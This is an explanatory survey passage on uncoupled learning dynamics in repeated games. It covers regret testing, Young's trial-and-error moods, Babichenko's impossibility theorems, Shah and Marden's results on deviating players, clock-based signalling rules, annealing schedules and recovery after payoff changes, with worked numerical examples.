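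The proof compares how long the players take to find an approximate equilibrium with how long they stay there. If both are dissatisfied, both are likely to pick new hats at the end of the day, and they may pick an equilibrium pair. With 11 hats each and uniform choices, each pair has a 1/121 chance of being picked. If only player 1 is dissatisfied, she may pick a hat that leaves them both dissatisfied, and they may then find an equilibrium the following day. Longer days don't increase the number of days this search takes, but they make the players exponentially less likely to leave an equilibrium by mistake. With long enough days, the players therefore spend nearly all their time near an equilibrium.

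The second step of the search can fail if player 2 has a strategy that is almost always best, since player 1 may be unable to make him dissatisfied. Another argument covers the case where the strategy is always best. But for any fixed set of parameters, the proof leaves out a small set of games in which a strategy is sometimes slightly worse than the best one but never much worse. Foster and Young didn't find one of these games in which the rule fails. A version with changing parameters, described in the next section, works in every two-player game.

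For matching pennies with payoffs of 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, the bounds in the theorem give a tolerance of about 0.0002, hats with 54,306 tickets and a call about once every 77,000 periods. A single day then lasts about 6.6 × 10^17 periods, or 21 years at a billion periods per second. These values are sufficient for the proof, but much shorter days may be enough.

Regret testing avoids the impossibility result for finite recall because the hat is a form of internal memory. A player who sees a misleading run of payoffs today keeps the same hat until the day ends. Hart and Mas-Colell's machines stop updating their memories once they accept a mixture, but regret testers keep testing and would respond if someone's payoffs changed.

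*Global Nash convergence of Foster and Young's regret testing*, by Germano and Lugosi, extended the method to almost all games with any number of players. In this version, a player sometimes picks a new mixed action even when she is satisfied. All players must use the same parameters and begin their days at the same time. The number of periods they need grows like a power of 1/ε, with an exponent at least proportional to the total number of actions in the game.

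### Moods and benchmarks

Players can reach a pure equilibrium without computing averages. Marden, Young, Arslan and Shamma showed that players in weakly acyclic games can do this by experimenting occasionally and keeping a new action only if it gives a higher payoff. *Learning by Trial and Error* (Young, 2008) gives a rule for a much larger class of games. Under this rule, each player remembers a benchmark action, a benchmark payoff and one of four moods.

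| Mood | What she plays | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| **Content** | Her benchmark action, or another at random with a small probability ε | She adopts an experiment if it pays more than her benchmark. If her payoff changes when she hasn't experimented, she becomes hopeful (after a rise) or watchful (after a fall) |
| **Hopeful** | Her benchmark action | If the payoff is still above the benchmark, she becomes content and raises the benchmark. If it is below, she becomes watchful |
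| **Watchful** | Her benchmark action | If the payoff is still below the benchmark, she becomes discontent. If it is above, she becomes hopeful |
| **Discontent** | Any action, uniformly at random | With some probability she becomes content, and her latest action and payoff become her benchmarks |

A hopeful or watchful player becomes content again if her payoff returns to the benchmark.

Shah and Marden use the following prisoner's dilemma, in which A means cooperating and B means defecting. Each cell gives player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

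| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.8 |
| **Player 1: B** | 0.8, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

Suppose both players are content at (A, A) and player 1 experiments with B. She gets 0.8 and adopts B. Player 2's payoff falls to 0, so he becomes watchful and, a period later, discontent. He then tries actions at random. This disturbs player 1, and eventually both may become content at (B, B), the only equilibrium.

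If player 1 now experiments with A, she gets 0 and returns to B. Player 2 gets 0.8 for one period and becomes hopeful, but his payoff then drops back to 0.2 and he is content again. The one-period wait prevents him from reacting to another player's failed experiment. To leave an equilibrium for good, players must make at least two experiments together or in close succession. For example, both might try A at once and find that it pays 0.5. With ε at 1 per cent, both experiment at once about once in 10,000 periods, whereas at (A, A) at least one player experiments about once in 50 periods.

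Young proved that players can play a pure equilibrium in as close to 100 per cent of periods as desired, provided they experiment rarely enough. If three players each experiment 1 per cent of the time, at least one of them is experimenting in about 3 per cent of periods, so in a game without ties they can be at an equilibrium at most about 97 per cent of the time.

The result covers every two-player game with a pure equilibrium. With more players, the game must also be interdependent, meaning that any group that doesn't include every player can change at least one outsider's payoff by changing its own actions. Games without payoff ties have this property. Interdependence allows discontent to spread until all players are searching at random and may find an equilibrium by chance.

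Young gives a three-player example of what can otherwise go wrong. Player 3's payoff never changes, so once she is content she never switches actions, even if the other two can reach an equilibrium only when she plays her other action. The example resembles the earlier one with a 1-recall player who is always indifferent.

No other completely uncoupled rule would solve this problem. Swapping the roles of player 3's two actions gives a second game. She receives the same constant payoff in both games, so under any such rule she plays each action as often in one game as in the other. But she needs to play one action most of the time in the first game and the other most of the time in the second. If her rule were merely uncoupled, she could at least see that the others kept switching.

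### Why play cannot settle

In *Completely uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibria*, Babichenko (2012) proved that no completely uncoupled rule makes play converge almost surely to a pure equilibrium in almost all games that have one. This holds even if the players remember their whole past and their rule can depend on the current period.

Two simple games show the difficulty. In the first, each player gets 0.5 from A and 0.2 from B, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is (A, A). The second is the prisoner's dilemma above, where the only equilibrium is (B, B). Suppose some completely uncoupled rule makes play settle on the equilibrium in both:

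1. The two players have the same actions available and know nothing that distinguishes them, so they follow the same rule.
2. In the first game, each player must eventually play A forever. The action sequences that end this way are infinite in number, but one could put them all in a numbered list. Their probabilities sum to 1, so at least one of them has a positive probability, q.
3. In the prisoner's dilemma, if both players follow that sequence, their actions always match. Each of them gets 0.5 from A and 0.2 from B, exactly as in the first game, so the rule prescribes the same probabilities as before.
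4. With probability at least q², they therefore play (A, A) forever in the prisoner's dilemma. This contradicts the assumption that play settles on an equilibrium almost surely.

These players would discover their mistake if just one of them tried B. But a completely uncoupled player who stops experimenting may do so when play is not at an equilibrium, and one who never stops will keep moving play away from equilibria. Such players can therefore be guaranteed to play a pure equilibrium in most periods, but not in every period from some date on.

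This example relies on two identical players, but Babichenko's theorem covers games in which the players' payoffs differ. Talebi reports that almost sure convergence becomes possible in almost all games if the players know how many players there are, or if each is assigned a different number. Players 1 and 2 could then use their numbers to follow different rules, so they would not have to move in step.

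An earlier version of the paper, *Completely Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibria* (Babichenko, 2010), shows that no finite-memory rule can guarantee even that the share of periods spent at a pure equilibrium converges to one in almost all games. A rule with finitely many states has only finitely many probabilities of experimenting, so it cannot keep lowering them towards zero.

Approximate equilibria are different because they let players keep experimenting. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a player who experiments with probability 0.01 in every period loses at most 0.01 on average, so she can experiment forever while her behaviour remains part of an ε-equilibrium. Babichenko found completely uncoupled rules under which the players almost surely play an ε-equilibrium from some date on. According to Talebi, this works in almost all games. For all games, the known guarantee is only that players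 play an ε-equilibrium in a share 1 − ε of periods, and no finite-memory rule can guarantee almost sure convergence.

### When one player departs from the rule

All these guarantees assume that every player follows the rule. Shah and Marden studied what happens when one player does not, for rules designed to maximise the sum of the players' payoffs instead of finding an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, such a rule should lead to (A, A), where the payoffs sum to 1.

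The starting point is an existing rule that resembles Young's but has only two moods, content and discontent. Discontent players choose at random. With payoffs between 0 and 1, a discontent player who receives u becomes content with probability ε^(1 − u), so higher payoffs make this more likely. The probability that all N players become content together is the product of these terms, ε^(N − total payoff). For ε = 0.01, this is 1 per cent at (A, A), 0.4 per cent at (B, A) and 0.06 per cent at (B, B). Once everybody is content, players repeat their actions until someone experiments, which is equally rare at every profile. As ε shrinks, the players therefore spend nearly all their time at the profile with the highest total payoff. The result requires an interdependent game.

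If player 1 always plays A, player 2 in effect chooses between payoffs of 0.5 and 0.8 and learns to play B. The total payoff falls to 0.8, even though A is player 1's action in the profile that maximizes it. If one player chooses at random in every period, the others' payoffs keep changing, so the others almost never stay content and in the long run play every profile about equally often.

A three-player example shows that a stubborn player can also make the others do badly by their own standard. Each cell lists the payoffs of players 1, 2 and 3.

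| Players 1 and 2 play | Player 3: A | Player 3: B |
|---|---|---|
| **A, A** | 0.1, 0, 0.1 | 0, 0.1, 0 |
| **A, B** | 0, 0.1, 0 | 0, 0.9, 0.1 |
| **B, A** | 0, 0.1, 0 | 0.1, 0, 0.1 |
| **B, B** | 0.1, 0, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0 |

The best profile is (A, B, B), with a total payoff of 1, and no other profile's total exceeds 0.2. When all three players follow the rule, they play the best profile nearly all the time. Now suppose player 3 always plays B, her action in that profile, instead of following the rule. Player 1 then gets 0 from A and 0.1 from B, whatever player 2 does, so she learns to play B. Player 2's best choice is then also B, so they end up at (B, B, B), where players 1 and 2 get 0.2 between them instead of 0.9.

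Player 1's payoff depends on player 2's action only when player 3 plays A. While player 3 was still switching actions, player 2's choices therefore sometimes affected player 1. Now that player 3 always plays B, they no longer affect her, so she cannot find out that gaining her extra 0.1 reduces player 2's payoff by 0.8.

Shah and Marden proved that no completely uncoupled rule can avoid such failures in every interdependent game. We can see why by changing one cell of the table, so that (A, B, B) gives 0, 0 and 0.1. If player 3 always plays B, the best outcomes require player 1 to play A in the original game and B in the new one. But in both games she gets 0 from A and 0.1 from B. Because she receives the same information, she must behave the same way, so she is wrong in at least one of them.

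Player 1's whole payoff function is the same in both games, so knowing it would not help her. Seeing player 2's actions might help her, because he could use them to signal that he wants her to play A. Shah and Marden suggest that a robust rule may require some communication or coordination.

A player may also depart from the rule deliberately. Suppose player 1 in the prisoner's dilemma follows the rule but treats a payoff of 0.2 as 0.01, 0.5 as 0.02 and 0.8 as 0.9, and leaves 0 unchanged. The players then behave as they would in a game with those payoffs, where the totals are 0.52 at (A, A), 0.8 at (A, B), 0.9 at (B, A) and 0.21 at (B, B). Play goes to (B, A), which has the highest total, and player 1 really gets 0.8 instead of 0.5. The same method works under every completely uncoupled rule that maximises the total payoff in all interdependent games, so under any such rule some player in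 some game gains by departing from it.

To choose suitable false payoffs, player 1 has to know something about player 2's payoffs, which a completely uncoupled player doesn't. However, Shah and Marden found another rule that leads to a deviating player's highest possible payoff in every interdependent game when the other players use the two-mood rule. To use it, she needs to know only that payoff, the smallest difference between any two of her payoffs, and the number of players.

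## Rules that may use the calendar

Suppose two uncoupled players with three actions each agree in advance to use their first actions as a code. Each has nine payoffs, one for every profile, and writes each payoff as a 10-bit number, for 90 bits in all. A choice among three actions carries about 1.58 bits, so both players can send all their payoffs simultaneously in 57 periods. From period 58 on, both know the whole game. They run the same calculation to find an equilibrium, and each plays their part of it.

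This also works for mixed equilibria, because the players can randomise with the calculated probabilities in every period. Ten bits distinguish 1,024 values, so if payoffs lie between 0 and 1, rounding changes each one by less than 0.0005. An equilibrium of the rounded game is therefore at worst a 0.001-equilibrium of the true one.

The rule is formally uncoupled, since each player uses only their own payoffs and what they have seen the other do. But both players end up knowing all the payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell therefore warn that uncoupledness can fail to restrict anything when rules are not stationary.

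To follow the code, a player has to know which digit comes next and remember the first 57 periods forever. A player with unlimited recall doesn't need a separate clock, because she can count the periods in her record. Stationarity therefore restricts players only if their memory is also limited.

If the players want only a pure equilibrium, they can send much less information. In a game without ties, three periods are enough, with each player playing the best reply to α, then to β, then to γ. With ties, there are seven possible sets of best replies to each action, which makes 343 possible patterns, and a player needs six periods to send one. In the 3-by-3 game, the players could play (γ, γ) from period 7 on, whereas the 2-recall rule needs 103.5 periods on average to settle there.

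Disclosing payoffs is slow when there are many players. If twenty players have two actions each, every player has over a million payoffs, and sending them at 10 bits per payoff takes about 10.5 million periods. The time grows exponentially with the number of players, and using a clock does not change this, because the lower bounds on communication apply to every uncoupled rule.

### Using the date to vote

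Players can also use the date without disclosing their payoffs. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, describe a rule under which everyone picks an action at random in odd periods. In even periods, each player signals whether her last action was a best reply, playing action 1 if it was and action 2 if it was not. Once everyone plays action 1 in an even period, the players return to the profile from the period before and repeat it forever.

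In the 3-by-3 game, each random try has a 1/9 chance of being (γ, γ) and takes two periods, including the vote, so the average wait is 18 periods. With a clock, players need to find the equilibrium by chance only once, rather than twice in a row as under the 2-recall rule. For twenty players with two actions each and one pure equilibrium, the clock cuts the average wait from 1.1 trillion periods to about 2.1 million.

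### Can stationary players send messages?

Under 2-recall, the players' record in a 3-by-3 game can take only 81 forms, but a single player could have any of 343 patterns of best replies. The record therefore cannot encode even one player's best replies, so the players have to test one profile at a time.

Longer recall leaves room for a code. With a recall of 22 periods, two players with three actions each could use the following stationary rule in any game with a pure equilibrium:

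- If the last eight profiles are identical, each player keeps her action if it is a best reply and otherwise switches.
- If someone has just broken such a run, the players spend the next six periods announcing their best replies. They then play the first pure equilibrium in alphabetical order eight times.
- In any other case, they repeat the last profile.

The players use the broken run as a clock. It stays in the record until they have finished, so they can always see how far they have got. The break and the announcements take only seven periods, too few to be mistaken for another run of eight. Players who have been repeating a wrong profile reach an equilibrium in the eighth period and stay there, although nobody knows the date.

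This method doesn't work for mixed equilibria, because the players' new actions eventually push the announcements out of the record. A machine with finite memory can keep the announcements. It needs about 2.4 × 10^27 states to count to 57 and store the other player's payoffs, equivalent to a memory of 29 profiles. Hart and Mas-Colell's search machine for a 0.2-equilibrium in the same games holds 121 profiles. Both machines are stationary, and the one that sends messages is smaller and more accurate.

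The best argument that stationarity limits hidden communication is that players with a fixed amount of memory can use only a fixed amount of information, however long they play. They therefore cannot disclose their payoffs to unlimited precision, and if the recall is short enough they cannot disclose them at all. But for any given precision, some finite machine is large enough. Hart and Mas-Colell describe longer recall as a larger common state space, which allows players to transmit more information. Stationarity also excludes rules such as the odd-and-even vote, in which players reveal only whether they are content with one profile at a time. The size of the memory therefore matters more for preventing disclosure than whether the players may look at the date.

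### What a fixed rule cannot reach

Stationarity limits what a rule can achieve when the equilibrium is mixed. Hart and Mas-Colell note that stationary rules with finite recall or finite memory can be expected to reach only approximate equilibria in general.

Matching pennies shows why. Suppose player 2 gets b instead of 1 when player 1 chooses heads and he chooses tails. In equilibrium, player 1 must then choose heads with probability 1/(1 + b), which can be any number between 0 and 1, depending on b. Her own payoffs do not depend on b, so an uncoupled rule gives her the same machine for every b. If the machine has a million states, she can play at most a million different mixed actions, so she can play the equilibrium probability exactly for at most a million values of b. Pure equilibria avoid this problem because there are only finitely many actions.

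To do better, players need to test their mixed actions ever more precisely and decide when to stop testing. In another procedure from *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, they keep the same mixed actions for T periods and use the last period to vote on whether anyone could have gained more than ρ. If they all vote that they could not have, they keep those mixed actions forever. With two players, two actions each, payoffs between 0 and 1, ρ = 0.1 and T = 2,000, the chance that they settle on something other than a 0.2-equilibrium is less than one in a trillion. But the chance is never zero, and players who make this mistake can never correct it. Regret testers can correct mistakes, but they also sometimes abandon a good equilibrium.

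### Tightening the tests

Foster and Young let the players keep testing but make the tests stricter over time, which they call annealing. The players agree on a sequence of targets, ε₁, ε₂ and so on, that falls to zero. In stage k, they use regret testing with parameters suited to ε_k. Halving ε cuts the tolerance to a quarter and makes the day at least 64 times as long. The stages change at random, with probabilities so low that the players usually have plenty of time to approach an equilibrium before the next change.

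Foster and Young proved that behaviour probabilities then converge in probability to the set of Nash equilibria in every two-player game. This includes the games that their proof for fixed parameters leaves out, because ε eventually becomes small compared with the slight payoff differences that cause the difficulty in those games.

A player with two actions has to store only seven numbers, including the number of the current stage, but these numbers can grow without limit. The players also need a clock or some other common signal, because they all have to be in the same stage.

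Convergence in probability still allows players to leave equilibrium infinitely often. Germano and Lugosi obtained almost sure convergence with a more careful schedule:

1. The players go through regimes numbered ℓ = 1, 2, 3 and so on, with targets ε_ℓ that have a finite sum, such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.
2. In regime ℓ, the tolerance is ε_ℓ plus ε_ℓ to the power ℓ. At the end of each day, even a satisfied player picks a new mixed action with probability ε_ℓ to the power ℓ.
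3. After each change of regime, a player searches only among mixed actions within √ε_ℓ of the one she was using before the change. If she finds a large regret, she searches the whole range again.

Once the parameters suit the game, the chance that a regime fails, meaning that it ends away from an ε_ℓ-equilibrium, is at most ε_ℓ. Because the targets ε_ℓ have a finite sum, almost surely only finitely many regimes fail (the Borel–Cantelli lemma). For example, if the targets halve each time and the parameters suit the game by regime 10, the chance of any later failure is below 0.1 per cent. Targets of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on would not be enough for this argument, because their sum is infinite.

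The schedule uses powers because the players don't know each other's payoffs. The probability of picking a new mixed action, for example, has to be less than some constant times some power of ε. The constant and the exponent depend on everyone's payoffs, so uncoupled players cannot calculate them. But ε_ℓ to the power ℓ eventually falls below any such bound, so the same schedule works without the players knowing either number.

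The local search in step 3 prevents the players from starting over in each regime. If they did start over, they would be far from equilibrium infinitely often, however good the later tests were.

With this schedule, the behaviour probabilities almost surely converge to a single exact equilibrium in almost all games, with any number of players. "Almost all" means that a game with randomly drawn payoffs qualifies with probability one. The proof excludes games with certain degenerate equilibria, such as equilibria that a tiny change in the payoffs can destroy.

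For those games, each player can add a small random number to each of her payoffs before play begins and play as if the altered payoffs were real. The altered game almost surely qualifies. If no payoff changes by more than 0.05, an exact equilibrium of the altered game is a 0.1-equilibrium of the original. Germano and Lugosi think it plausible that gradually shrinking these changes would give exact convergence in all games, but they did not work out the proof.

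The actions played need not settle even when the equilibrium is pure. The players draw their mixed actions from a continuous range, so every action almost surely keeps a positive probability, though the probabilities of actions outside the equilibrium shrink to zero.

Germano and Lugosi's players share only a schedule, not their payoffs. They could fix the schedule before seeing the game, and each player responds to her own regrets. The rule is therefore consistent with the purpose of uncoupledness, although it isn't stationary. It needs unbounded memory, because the players have to average over longer and longer days. If the targets halve each time, a day lasts close to a million periods in the third regime and over 20 billion in the fourth.

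### Recovering from a disturbance

A stationary rule that succeeds from every starting state recovers from errors in play. Jaggard and colleagues would call such a rule self-stabilising. If it works in every game with a pure equilibrium, the players can also recover from a change in payoffs, because the current record is a starting state for the new game.

Suppose two players, each with three actions, have settled on an equilibrium. Player 2's payoffs then change, and the new game also has a pure equilibrium. Under either rule, the players settle on an equilibrium of the new game, even if player 1 does not know that anything has changed. This takes at most 108 periods on average under the 2-recall rule, and at most 26 periods under the deterministic 3-recall rule.

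If payoffs changed later, players who had sent their payoffs only in the first 57 periods would keep playing the old equilibrium for ever. They could send their payoffs again every 1,000 periods, which would take up 5.7 per cent of their time. They would then recover from changes in payoffs without using a stationary rule, but only if their clocks agreed. If player 2's clock were one period slow, he would misread the code every time. A stationary rule can also fail to recover, as Hart and Mas-Colell's finite-memory rule with its frozen record shows.

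Fading experiments cause a different problem. Suppose the players of the 3-by-3 game use stay-or-randomise, except that a best-replying player experiments with a random action in period t with probability 1/t². Play can reach (γ, γ) from another profile only if the one player who is best-replying there experiments. If they start at (α, α) in period 1, the chance that no such experiment ever happens is (1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)…, which equals one half. If a mistake takes them away from the equilibrium in period 1,000, the chance that they never return is at least 99.9 per cent. With probabilities of 1/t, they would always reach the equilibrium eventually, but would also leave it infinitely often.

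Germano and Lugosi's players can respond to a change in payoffs at any date, because a large regret makes them search the whole range again. But they calculate their regrets only at the end of each day, and the days get longer, so the later the change comes, the longer they take to notice it. Repeated changes are harder to handle. According to *Learning in Time-Varying Monotone Network Games with Dynamic Populations* (2024), the convergence guarantees in several earlier papers on games with changing payoffs hold only if the changes diminish over time.

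Some of this delay seems unavoidable when the equilibrium is mixed. To detect a possible gain of size ρ when play is random, a player needs on the order of 1/ρ² observations, or about 10,000 for a gain of 0.01. Players who want to get ever closer to an exact equilibrium therefore need ever larger samples, so they respond more slowly when the game changes.
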